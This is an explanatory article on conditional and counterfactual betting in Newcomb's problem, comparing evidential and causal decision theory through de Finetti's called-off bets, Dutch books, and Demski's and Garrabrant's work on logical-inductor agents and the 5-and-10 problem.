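# Bets on what an unchosen act would have brought: conditional and counterfactual betting in Newcomb's problem

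## Newcomb's problem and the two ways to bet on an act

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent may take one or both of two boxes, which a reliable predictor has already filled according to its forecast of the choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. Philosophers still disagree about it, and much of their disagreement concerns counterfactuals, which are conditional statements about hypothetical situations. For example, someone who took one box can ask what taking both would have brought, and people can bet on the answer. Because the agent never took both boxes, nobody saw the result, so the bettors need some other way to decide what the bet pays.

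### The Newcomb game

Abram Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with small sums, which keeps the arithmetic easy. A small box holds $1. A big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the big box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both ("two-boxing"). In the usual version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the small box holds $1,000, the big box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is reliable but not necessarily perfect.

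| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the big box only | $10 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $11 | $1 |

The predictor in the small version never errs, so only two of these four payoffs ever occur: $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing. The $11 and $0 payoffs would require a wrong prediction. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether a rational agent should still take them into account.

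Nozick presented the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing to a general audience in 1974, when Gardner gave him most of a *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The argument for one-boxing is that an agent who takes only the big box will almost certainly find it full, while an agent who takes both will almost certainly find it empty. The argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so the money is either in the big box or not, and in both cases the two boxes together hold more than the big box alone. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, since one act does better than the other in every possible state of the world. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and 22 proposed some way to cheat or rejected the set-up as impossible.

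Nozick leaned towards dominance and defended it with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men is his father, one of whom died young of an inherited disease. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would be a sign that he carries the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. Two-boxers think their choice is related to the contents of the big box in the same way. Nozick cautioned that the parallel does not settle the matter, because whatever makes the man's case clear and Newcomb's problem difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently.

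### Two values for the same act

Each side has a formula for the value of an act, and the formulas differ only in the probabilities used to weight the payoffs. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest conditional expectation, written E(U | act), which is the payoff U that one expects on learning that the agent performs the act. To compute it, one weights each possible payoff by its conditional probability given the act. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A.

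Let p be the probability, just before the choice, that the agent one-boxes, and suppose that p is 1/2. The predictor is perfect, so the big box is full in just those cases in which the agent one-boxes. The probability that the agent one-boxes and the box is full is therefore 1/2. Dividing by the probability of one-boxing, also 1/2, gives 1. Given one-boxing, a full box is certain, and by the same steps an empty box is certain given two-boxing:

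E(U | one-box) = 1 × $10 + 0 × $0 = $10

E(U | two-box) = 0 × $11 + 1 × $1 = $1

An agent who follows EDT one-boxes. The value of p makes no difference here, as long as neither act has probability zero.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, written C(U | act): the payoff that the agent thinks the act would bring. Robert Stalnaker suggested the calculation in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. Stalnaker's idea was to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional. One asks how likely it is that, if the agent were to take both boxes, the prediction would have been one-boxing. The act comes after the prediction and does not cause it, so this probability is the same as the plain probability that the prediction was one-boxing,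 which is 1/2. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a sum over outcomes: the probability that the outcome would result if one performed the act, times the value of the outcome. In the Newcomb game the sums are:

C(U | one-box) = 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × $0 = $5

C(U | two-box) = 1/2 × $11 + 1/2 × $1 = $6

For other values of p, the result is 10p dollars for one-boxing and 1 + 10p dollars for two-boxing. The difference is always the dollar in the small box, so an agent who reasons this way two-boxes.

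The two camps agree on how much the agent will take home on average, but disagree on how to divide that total between the acts. If each act has probability 1/2, the first pair of numbers gives an average of $5.50 (half of $10 plus half of $1), and so does the second (half of $5 plus half of $6). The totals also agree for every other value of p.

Some theorists think that a perfect predictor settles the problem in favor of one-boxing, because the agent is then choosing between $10 and $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this, citing Howard Sobel. An agent who one-boxes is certain to get the larger prize, but would still have done better by taking both boxes. In the small game, this reply claims that two-boxing would have brought $11. An opponent who thinks it would have brought $1 disagrees about a counterfactual, and no agent ever receives $11 in any round of the game.

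The name "CDT" is used in two ways. Philosophers usually read the "would" in terms of physical causes, so the contents of the boxes stay fixed whatever the agent does. Demski applies the name to every decision theory that relies on counterfactuals of any kind. The values $5 and $6 assume that the contents do not depend on the act (the physical hypothesis). Demski contrasts this with a logical hypothesis, on which the prediction would match the act, so one-boxing would bring $10 and two-boxing $1. An agent who believed the logical hypothesis would one-box and still follow CDT in Demski's sense. His usage has some precedent, since Gallow argues that all the founders of causal decision theory built it on counterfactuals but disagreed about how to interpret them and how much is determinate about what would have happened.

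### How a price expresses a belief

Both hypotheses assign a dollar value to an act, and people can trade on that value. Probability theory has long linked belief to price. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the link with a unit bet, which pays £1 if some proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Somebody who is 80 per cent confident of rain expects an average return of 80 pence from a unit bet on rain, so the bet is worth at most that much to them. Conversely, one can infer a person's degree of belief from the highest price they would pay for the bet.

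The same goes for claims with more than two possible payoffs. For example, a claim that pays whatever the agent receives in one round of the Newcomb game is worth $5.50, the average computed above, when p is 1/2. In a market, p is the price in dollars of a claim that pays $1 if the agent one-boxes. If that claim trades at 50 cents, the market's probability of one-boxing is 1/2.

A trader who thinks a claim is priced too low buys it, and one who thinks it is priced too high can sell it short, which means selling it without owning it. The short seller collects the price now and owes the buyer whatever the claim turns out to pay. Suppose that a claim paying $1 if the agent one-boxes costs 60 cents. A short seller gains 60 cents if the agent two-boxes and loses 40 cents if the agent one-boxes. Buying a $1 claim on two-boxing for 40 cents has the same two results, so selling a bet on a proposition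 is equivalent to buying a bet on its negation. Short selling lets sceptics bet against a claim, so that optimists are not the only traders who can move its price.

Philosophers use such prices to test beliefs for consistency. Suppose somebody pays 40 cents for a $1 claim on one event and 20 cents for a $1 claim on a second event that excludes the first, and also sells for 50 cents a $1 claim that one or the other will happen. That person loses 10 cents whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the person when offered but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* warns against reading too much into the threatened loss, since a person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit the inconsistency.

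The price a person puts on a bet can also fail to reflect how likely they think they are to win it. A pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so people do not value bets purely by their average return. Another reason is that making a bet can change the chance of winning it. Schwarz's example is a bet that one will buy no bets today, which one loses by buying it. This difficulty arises easily in Newcomb's problem because the bets concern an agent's own choice, and an agent who has bet heavily on one-boxing has a new reason to one-box. The difficulty is smaller if the stakes are small and the bettors are people other than the agent.

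### A refunded bet and an open one

Suppose a buyer wants to bet on two-boxing before the agent has chosen. Two contracts are possible, and their wording differs by little more than the word "would".

In a conditional bet, the buyer pays $4 for whatever the agent receives by two-boxing, and the seller returns the $4 if the agent one-boxes. If the agent two-boxes, the buyer receives $1, for a net loss of $3.

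Under a counterfactual bet, the buyer pays $4 for whatever two-boxing would bring. If the agent two-boxes, the payoff is again $1, because what the act would bring is what it did bring. If the agent one-boxes, the seller keeps the $4 but still owes the buyer what two-boxing would have brought.

Opening the boxes does not settle a bet on what two-boxing would have brought. The agent has one-boxed, and buyer and seller agree that the big box held $10 and the small box $1. The buyer, who accepts the physical hypothesis, asks for the total of $11. The seller, who accepts the logical hypothesis, replies that the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and left the big box empty, and offers $1. The buyer calculates a $7 profit on the bet, while the seller calculates that the buyer lost $3. The parties to a bet on a horse race can look up the result, but this buyer and seller already have all the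 evidence they will ever get and still disagree by $10.

They could let somebody's beliefs decide what a claim on "what two-boxing would have brought" pays once the agent has one-boxed, but then they must say whose beliefs, and as of when. Even a single believer in the physical hypothesis gives different answers at different times. Before the choice, with p at 1/2, the believer values two-boxing at $6. After learning that the agent one-boxed, the believer is sure that the big box was full and values two-boxing at $11.

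### Where the question arose

The question comes from a discussion of an April 2021 post by Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which listed the post among its updates the following month (MIRI, 2021). The post argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations, though Demski presented it as a rough write-up and had yet to work out the formal theory. In one part, an agent plays the Newcomb game repeatedly and at first mostly believes the physical hypothesis. When this agent one-boxes and receives $10, Demski wrote, the value of two-boxing moves to $11, and traders who had bet on $1 have probably lost their money for good. Bunthut, in *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies*, did not see where the betting came from, and asked why the agent's beliefs after one-boxing should determine the payoff for two-boxing.

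Demski brought in betting because he pictured the agent as a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner whose probabilities are the prices in a market. All learning in a logical inductor, he told Bunthut, happens through traders making bets. Traders gain money when their bets succeed and lose it when they fail, and the more money a trader has, the more it influences later prices, which are the agent's beliefs.

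The same history of play can therefore move the agent towards either view of Newcomb's problem, depending on the payoff rule. Suppose the agent one-boxes and earns $10. The traders who hold the physical hypothesis profit if an open claim on two-boxing then pays $11, and those who hold the logical hypothesis profit if it pays $1. If the market refunds the bet, the round does not affect the disagreement about two-boxing, and traders win or lose only on their forecasts for one-boxing. Demski's own standard was that an agent should not keep expecting less from one-boxing when one-boxing has repeatedly earned it more. But a believer in the physical hypothesis can accept every figure in the agent's record and still reply that two-boxing would have added a dollar each time.

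## Conditional bets, which are refunded when the act is not performed

A bet on two-boxing is refunded if the agent does not two-box, so the buyer and seller never have to agree on what two-boxing would have brought. Bets of this kind are common in sport, and a settled theory links their price to conditional probability.

### De Finetti's called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) built his account of conditional probability on bets that are called off if a condition fails. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (2021) traces the idea to a typescript that de Finetti dated September 1928. In his example, a person bets that a coin will show heads if thrown, and then does not throw it. Standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so the bettor spoke truly. De Finetti pointed out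 that the bettor still could not claim to have won. He concluded that such a bet needs a third result besides true and false, which he called "insignificant".

In lectures at Trieste in 1932, de Finetti gave the example of two people who bet on whether team A will win a football match and agree that a draw makes the bet void. He told his students that the bettors are betting on the statement that if one of the teams wins, it will be team A.

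In Newcomb's problem, de Finetti's rule and the logician's "if" settle bets differently. Suppose one person bets that if the agent two-boxes, the payoff will be $1, and another bets that it will be $11. If the agent then one-boxes, both statements are true by the logician's standard because the agent did not two-box, so both people would collect. Under de Finetti's rule, both get their money back.

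### Building a refund from ordinary bets

Let B be the condition and A the claim at issue. A conditional bet on A given B costs x dollars. If B is true, the bet pays $1 if A is also true and nothing otherwise. If B is false, the bettor gets the x dollars back.

A bettor can make this bet without a special contract, because two ordinary bets produce the same payoffs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both give the method. Suppose a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The bettor then buys one share of "A and B" and x shares of "not B", which supply the refund.

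| | A and B | B but not A | Not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share of "A and B" | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| x shares of "not B" | $0 | $0 | $x |
| Both together | $1 | $0 | $x |

For the last column to be a true refund, the two purchases together must cost exactly x. At prices equal to the probabilities, this gives an equation:

x = P(A and B) + x × P(not B)

Since P(not B) is 1 − P(B), moving the second term to the left leaves x × P(B) = P(A and B), and so

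x = P(A and B) / P(B)

The right-hand side is the ratio formula for P(A|B), the conditional probability of A given B. One share of "A and B" plus P(A|B) shares of "not B" therefore costs P(A|B), and returns that sum if B is false. The formula requires P(B) to be above zero because it divides by P(B).

De Finetti's football match illustrates the recipe. Suppose the market gives team A a 45 per cent chance of winning, team B 30 per cent, and a draw 25 per cent. The probability that either team wins is 0.75, so the probability that team A wins, given no draw, is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. One share of "team A wins" costs 45 cents and 0.6 shares of "draw" cost 15 cents, for a total of 60 cents. The holder receives $1 if team A wins, nothing if team B wins, and the 60 cents back if there is a draw.

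Suppose somebody will pay 70 cents for the conditional bet while trading the ordinary shares at the prices above. A bookmaker sells them the conditional bet for 70 cents and buys one share of "team A wins" and 0.7 shares of "draw" for 62.5 cents. Those shares pay what the bookmaker owes in each of the three cases, so the bookmaker keeps 7.5 cents whatever the result. At any price other than 60 cents, one side can make a Dutch book against the other.

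De Finetti published his own proof of the ratio formula in *La prévision* (1937), the text of a lecture in Paris. As Baratgin sets it out, the proof uses a bet on "A and B" at price a, a bet on B at price b, and a conditional bet on A given B at price c. In each of the three possible outcomes, the bettor's total gain is a sum of the three stakes, each multiplied by a number that depends on the prices. This gives three linear equations in the three unknown stakes. Unless the determinant of this system is zero, the equations can be solved for any choice of gains, so an opponent could choose stakes that win money in all three outcomes. The determinant is a − bc, so to prevent this c must equal a/b.

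In a 1931 paper, de Finetti considered defining conditional probability as this ratio, which would have made the proof unnecessary. He decided against it because the rule for multiplying probabilities would then be true only by definition. He wanted conditional probability to have its own meaning, as the price a person puts on a bet that is called off if the condition fails. The ratio formula then follows from the requirement that the person's prices not guarantee a loss.

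A further argument connects the price of a conditional bet with what a person will believe after learning that the condition holds. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for the conditional bet on team A, but plans to value a $1 claim on team A at only 50 cents if they hear that the match was not a draw. A bookmaker sells them the bet for 60 cents and, if there is no draw, buys it back for 50 before anyone hears who won. The bookmaker earns 10 cents if there is no draw and nothing if there is one. To profit in both cases, the bookmaker also sells the person, for 7.5 cents, a claim that pays 10 cents if there is no draw. The person now loses 7.5 cents whatever the result.

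The encyclopedia notes, following Bas van Fraassen, that the bookmaker can rely on this strategy only if the person has decided in advance to change their mind in the deviant way. The argument does not show that everyone must have a plan for changing their mind. But someone who does plan ahead should set the same price for a conditional bet today as they expect to set after learning that the condition holds.

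These bets need no judge, because people can observe whether there was a draw and who won, and the buyer fixes the size of the refund at purchase. Later changes in opinion about the match do not affect the refund. Similarly, in the Newcomb game, the parties need only see which act the agent performed and how much money the agent received.

### From probabilities to dollars

A bet on an act's payoff, U, works in the same way, except that the main claim pays U instead of a fixed $1. A bet that costs x combines a claim that pays U if the agent performs the act, and nothing otherwise, with x shares of "the agent does not perform the act". When U can take several values, the first claim is a bundle that contains, for each possible amount u, u shares of "the agent performs the act and receives u dollars".

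Setting the cost equal to the refund gives the same equation as before, with the value of the first claim in place of P(A and B). The conditional expectation E(U | act) is the solution, equal to that value divided by the probability of the act.

When the probability of one-boxing in the Newcomb game, p, is 1/2, a claim that pays $10 if the agent one-boxes is worth $5. Ten hedging shares of "the agent two-boxes" cost another $5, so the conditional bet on one-boxing costs $10. For two-boxing, the main claim pays $1 half the time and is worth 50 cents, and the single hedging share costs 50 cents, for a total of $1. Other values of p change the two parts but not the sum. For one-boxing, the parts are 10p and 10(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $10.

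Fair prices for conditional bets are thus the numbers on which evidential decision theory relies, $10 and $1.

### Trading against the physical hypothesis's figures

Now imagine a market that prices conditional bets at the physical hypothesis's figures instead, 10p dollars for one-boxing and 1 + 10p for two-boxing.

A trader who accepts the logical hypothesis thinks that the first price is too low and the second too high, so the trader buys the bet on one-boxing for 10p and sells the bet on two-boxing for 1 + 10p. If the agent one-boxes, the trader collects $10 on the first bet and refunds the buyer of the second, for a gain of 10 − 10p. If the agent two-boxes, the trader gets back the price of the first bet and pays out $1 on the second, for a gain of 10p. The trader profits in both cases, as long as p is neither 0 nor 1.

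| p | Gain if the agent one-boxes | Gain if the agent two-boxes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $9.90 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 0.1 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.9 | $1.00 | $9.00 | $1.80 |

At p = 1/2 the trader makes $5 whatever the agent does. The average gain is 20p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes predictable, because the two hypotheses then nearly agree about the value of the act the agent will probably perform. If the agent is almost certain to two-box, for example, two-boxing is worth barely more than $1 under the physical hypothesis. One-boxing is worth almost nothing under that hypothesis, far less than one-boxers actually receive, but a trader can profit from this error only in the rare rounds when the agent one-boxes.

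Demski observes that the logical hypothesis is correct about whichever act the agent performs. Since bets on the other act are refunded, traders who bet on this hypothesis profit steadily. Traders who keep betting on the physical figures lose money in every round, and the prices move to $10 and $1. An agent who reads the value of its acts from these prices will come to one-box, which is how Demski wanted a learning agent to behave.

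A defender of two-boxing can accept this calculation and reply that the traders lost money because they used the wrong estimates to price their bets. They estimated what each act *would* bring, but a bet that is refunded when the act is not performed pays only according to what the act *does* bring when it is performed. A careful two-boxer prices the conditional bets at $10 and $1, like everyone else, and loses nothing. The traders' losses therefore count against the physical hypothesis only if what an act would bring is the same as what one should expect on learning that the agent performs it, and two-boxers deny this.

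### How a bad price can survive

The calculation above assumed that the agent might perform either act. Refunds work much less well when the prices determine which act the agent performs, because a trader can then place a false bet and prevent the act that would test it.

The standard illustration is a choice between $5 and $10, which ought to be trivial. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes informally how it can go wrong. An agent knows that it always picks the larger sum. It supposes that it will take the $5, infers that $5 must then be more than $10, and so takes the $5. The agent's mistake is to use its own good judgement as evidence about an act that this judgement would have ruled out.

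Scott Garrabrant showed that a betting market can produce the same result. His market is a logical inductor, the kind of idealised reasoner Demski modelled his agent on. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and improves them over time. The statements include claims about what long computations will output, so an agent that is itself a program can consult such a market about its own next action.

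The agent in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) faces the choice once a day. Its utility is the sum it takes divided by ten, so $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. Each day it looks up two conditional expectations in the market, the utility given that it takes the $5 and the utility given that it takes the $10. It takes the $5 if the first number is higher, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would hope that the agent eventually learns to take the $10. Garrabrant described a logical inductor with which it settles on the $5 instead:

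1. A single trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. Each day this trader spends everything on conditional contracts. It uses them to hold the expected utility of taking the $5 at about 0.5, which is accurate, and that of taking the $10 at about 0, which is absurd.
3. The other traders are too poor to move either price by much.
4. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
5. The contracts on the $5 settle at 0.5, the price at which the trader dealt. The contracts on the $10 are void, and everyone gets a refund.
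6. The rich trader has as much money as before and does the same the next day.

The trick works only if each day's results reach the market before the next day's trading. Garrabrant added that if the results arrive late, the trader can act only on days spaced far enough apart.

The trader risks nothing by setting the absurd price, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the trader sells 100 contracts on taking the $10, at one cent each, and each pays the agent's utility in dollars. If the agent took the $10, the trader would collect $1 and owe $100. But the one-cent price keeps the agent from taking the $10, so the trader refunds the $1 and owes nothing. The honest traders who bought the contracts were right about what the contracts would pay, but they only get their money back, so they never earn the wealth they would need to correct the price.

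The ratio formula also shows the problem. As traders learn that the agent always takes the $5, the probability of taking the $10 falls towards zero. If it reaches one in a thousand, a share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets a utility of 1" should cost a tenth of a cent. The rich trader can then move the conditional expectation from 1 to 0 just by pushing the price of that share from a tenth of a cent to nothing. When both numbers in a ratio are tiny, a small error in one can move the result from one extreme to the other.

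The same scheme would trap an evidential agent in the Newcomb game. A rich trader could hold the conditional price of two-boxing at its correct value of $1 and the conditional price of one-boxing at zero. An agent who chose by these prices would two-box in every round. The predictor would foresee this and leave the big box empty, so the agent would collect only $1 each time. Refunds lead to the right prices when the agent sometimes performs each act, but if the agent never performs an act, every bet on it is refunded and the trader loses no money by keeping its price wrong.

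### Whether the difficulty is real

Readers of Garrabrant's post disagreed about how much the example proves. The commenter cousin_it noted that some idealised agents handle the problem without a special rule that makes them try each act. These agents reason about what is provable, or can consult an oracle that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The commenter took this as a sign that the fault lies in the approximation, not in the ideal it approximates.

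Sam Eisenstat, whose discussions with Demski helped shape the later work on counterfactuals, agreed about this example. The agent's utility is defined as a tenth of what it takes, so a short proof shows that taking the $10 yields 1. A logical inductor would price the contracts correctly if it respected simple logical relations between statements and gave probability 1 to whatever had been proved. But Eisenstat saw the example as an illustration of harder cases, in which an agent lacks the computing power to prove what its acts lead to and must generalise from experience, which it doesn't have for acts it has never taken.

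A later post, *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), called Garrabrant's argument invalid even for ordinary logical inductors. It cites the rule that keeps traders within their budgets, which scales a trade down according to how much the trader might lose. A trader who buys shares in a proved statement cannot lose, so once a proof appears that taking the $10 pays $10, a small trader's purchases of shares in that statement are limited only by the largest number it can name. Those purchases outweigh the rich trader's bets, and the agent takes the $10.

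The post also offers a modified rule that limits how many shares a trader can buy based on its wealth. The resulting market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders could exploit it, but the post reports that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it. Under this rule, a rich trader can keep enforcing a price. The loophole therefore depends on a detail of the budget rule. It also requires a proof of the payoff, which Eisenstat's harder cases lack.

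Another objection appeals to the defining property of a logical inductor, which is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it. A commenter on the 2023 post *demons from the 5 and 10verse* argued that the market's losses are therefore bounded, so a hostile trader might succeed with the trick once but could not keep repeating it. This does not answer Garrabrant's construction, in which the rich trader takes no money from the market because it trades at a correct price on one act and gets refunds on the other. The agent loses $5 a day, but the guarantee against exploitation does not cover the agent's income.

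William_S, another reader of Garrabrant's post, asked whether the difficulty depended on one trader having most of the wealth. If so, one could add new traders before each decision, with enough money to keep the probability of every act above some minimum, and the rich trader would lose its money betting against them. Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often study the worst case, such as a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

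He was more definite in doubting that the remedy would work. Raising the market's probability that the agent will take the $10 costs the rich trader nothing on its conditional contracts, because they are still void if the agent takes the $5. The trader can lose money on them only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. Garrabrant had considered making the agent try every act at random with a small probability, but had warned that an agent facing many decisions would eventually do something disastrous.

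## Counterfactual bets, which stay open after the choice

A hostile trader can keep the price of an unperformed act absurdly low because every bet on that act ends in a refund. Counterfactual bets have no refund, so traders with false views risk money on both acts in every round. In the Newcomb game, however, this makes it harder for the market to learn. Traders who accept the logical hypothesis profit in every round if the market refunds bets on the unperformed act, but they only break even if those bets stay open and the physical hypothesis sets the prices.

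### A share in a counterfactual

Traders in a logical inductor buy and sell shares in sentences. Demski proposed adding a new kind of sentence, C(A|B), which means that A would be true if B were. He called this counterfactual "basic" because it is a separate part of the language and traders need not derive its price from the prices of other sentences.

A claim on the payoff of an act is a bundle of shares in counterfactual sentences. Under the physical hypothesis, two-boxing would bring either $11 or $1, so the bundle contains eleven shares of "two-boxing would bring $11" and one share of "two-boxing would bring $1". When p is 1/2, each sentence has probability 1/2, so the eleven shares cost $5.50 and the single share costs 50 cents. The total, $6, is the counterfactual expectation C(U | two-box).

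A reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggested treating the counterfactual as a kind of probability rather than a proposition, a measure of how strongly one expects A if B were the case. Demski replied that he had been leaning that way and had not separated the two readings sharply. The one important difference he saw was that a proposition, unlike a probability, can form part of a longer sentence. His account of the betting relies on propositions, because a trader can keep holding shares in "two-boxing would bring $11" after the agent has one-boxed.

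### Permissive CDT

Demski gave the name "Permissive CDT" to a decision theory, based on an idea of Eisenstat's, that puts very few limits on counterfactuals. Demski had long resisted decision theories based on counterfactuals because he could not see how anyone would find out which ones were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think anyone needed to. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs to fit together (the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1, for example) but does not prescribe the beliefs themselves. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise consist of a few coherence rules and leave the rest to the agent.

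Permissive CDT has one fixed axiom:

C(A|B) and B together imply A

If A would be true given B, and B is true, then A must be true. Demski allows further axioms as long as they still allow a rational agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. The agent always performs the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, and no rule forces it to try the others. Demski thinks this theory is wrong, but found it plausible enough to set out carefully before arguing against it.

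Under the axiom, performing an act tests beliefs about what it would bring. Suppose the agent one-boxes and receives $10. The sentence "one-boxing would bring $0" must then be false, because otherwise the axiom would imply that the agent received nothing. A trader who bought shares in that sentence loses the money spent on them. An agent that doubts a hypothesis about an act can therefore test it by performing the act.

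Philosophers call this axiom modus ponens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, most theorists accept it for simple counterfactuals, but it faces apparent counterexamples when one counterfactual contains another. In an example from R. A. Briggs, a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not given the order. The soldier did shoot, so by modus ponens the prisoner would have died even without the order. That seems false, because a loyal soldier would not have fired without it. The claims in the Newcomb game avoid this problem because they concern only sums of money.

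Demski's account of the betting also needs a principle stronger than the axiom. He holds that once the agent has one-boxed and received $10, the price of the claim on one-boxing must move to $10. The axiom rules out every other sum, but it does not imply that one-boxing would bring $10. The stronger principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls And-to-If, is that when A and B are both true, A would be true if B were.

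People seem to rely on this principle when they talk about bets. If a friend says you would win if you bet on heads, and you make the bet and the coin lands heads, the friend claims to have been right. But it sounds odd to infer from one toss of a fair coin that the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. Lewis and Stalnaker both defended the principle and attributed the oddness to how people use such sentences in conversation.

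Alternatively, one could assume that for each act there is exactly one sum that the act would bring. Once the axiom rules out the other sums, only $10 is left. Demski considered such a requirement but warned that too many logical rules might make it impossible to reason about acts the agent already knows it will not perform. Either addition gives him the price he wants.

The axiom implies nothing about an act that the agent does not perform. After the agent one-boxes, one trader can claim that two-boxing would have brought $11, another $1, and a third a million dollars, all without contradicting the axiom or anything that anyone has observed.

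Like Garrabrant, Demski worried that forced exploration would be disastrous, so he preferred an agent that experiments only when the information is worth it. He hoped to prove that such an agent learns well under favourable conditions, for instance if it knows that no act is catastrophic. He suspected that the proof would also have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, since experiments alone cannot tell apart hypotheses on which the payoff an act would bring depends on which act the agent actually takes. A supporter of Permissive CDT would then say that the agent can choose among these hypotheses only by how plausible it finds them. Demski disagreed and used the Newcomb game to show what goes wrong.

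### Predictable and unpredictable choices

In Demski's example, most of the market accepts the physical hypothesis and a minority trader accepts the logical one. The agent compares the overall value of its two acts, including what it might learn for later rounds. If one act looks much better, the traders know the agent will choose it. As long as the physical hypothesis dominates, that act is two-boxing.

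Such a round gives the market very little information, because the act the agent will probably perform has nearly the same value under both hypotheses. If p is 0.02, for example, two-boxing is worth $1.20 under one and $1 under the other.

An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis would one-box only as an experiment. It thinks one-boxing costs it $1 in the current round, so it will hesitate only if it values the information at about $1. When it hesitates, the traders have trouble predicting its choice, and p may be close to 1/2. One-boxing is then worth $5 and two-boxing $6 under the physical hypothesis, compared with $10 and $1 under the logical hypothesis. Whichever act the agent performs, the logical figure matches the payoff and the physical figure is off by $5, so it looks as though the physical traders should lose money.

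But the $5 and $6 are averages over two possible states of the big box. Each hypothesis can be written out as complete answers to the question of what both acts would bring:

| | One-boxing would bring | Two-boxing would bring | Observation that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis, big box full | $10 | $11 | Agent two-boxes and receives $1 |
| Physical hypothesis, big box empty | $0 | $1 | Agent one-boxes and receives $10 |
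| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 | None that occurs in the game |

Every round rules out one version of the physical hypothesis and never the logical hypothesis, but this does not by itself show that the logical hypothesis gains ground. Suppose an observer gives the logical hypothesis a probability of 20 per cent and each version of the physical hypothesis 40 per cent. The agent one-boxes and receives $10, which rules out the empty box. Sharing out the lost 40 per cent in proportion would raise the logical hypothesis from 20 per cent to a third.

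This calculation leaves out the predictor. Believers in the physical hypothesis know that the predictor is perfect, so they expect the agent to one-box exactly when the big box is full. Before the choice, their 80 per cent consists of 40 per cent for "full box, and the agent one-boxes" and 40 per cent for "empty box, and the agent two-boxes". The 20 per cent for the logical hypothesis also splits into 10 per cent for each act. Learning that the agent one-boxed leaves 40 per cent on the physical hypothesis and 10 per cent on the logical one, so the ratio is still four to one.

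The observed payoffs would quickly lower the market's weight on a different hypothesis, on which the contents of the box have nothing to do with the choice. If the box were full half the time regardless of the act, each of the four payoffs, including $11 and $0, would occur in a quarter of the rounds. A result of $10 for one-boxing would have a probability of 1/4 on this hypothesis and 1/2 on the other two, so every round would halve its weight relative to theirs, and ten rounds would reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The physical hypothesis would not lose weight this way, because it includes the predictor's perfect record and differs from the logical hypothesis only about what the unchosen act would have brought.

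### The bets at even odds

The same cancellation appears in the traders' accounts. Demski treats the price of a claim after the choice as its payoff because of how a logical inductor trades. Suppose p is 1/2 and the physical hypothesis sets the prices. A trader who accepts the logical hypothesis buys one claim on one-boxing for $5, believing it to be worth $10, and sells short one claim on two-boxing for $6, believing it to be worth $1. The trader expects to make $10 in total.

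If the agent one-boxes and receives $10, the claim on one-boxing moves to $10. Most traders now believe that the big box was full, so the claim on two-boxing moves to $11. If the agent two-boxes and receives $1, the claim on two-boxing moves to $1. Most traders now believe that the big box was empty, so the claim on one-boxing falls to zero.

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on one-boxing, bought for $5 | Moves to $10: gain of $5 | Moves to $0: loss of $5 |
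| Claim on two-boxing, sold for $6 | Moves to $11: loss of $5 | Moves to $1: gain of $5 |
| Total | $0 | $0 |
| Total if the market refunds bets on the unperformed act | Gain of $5 | Gain of $5 |

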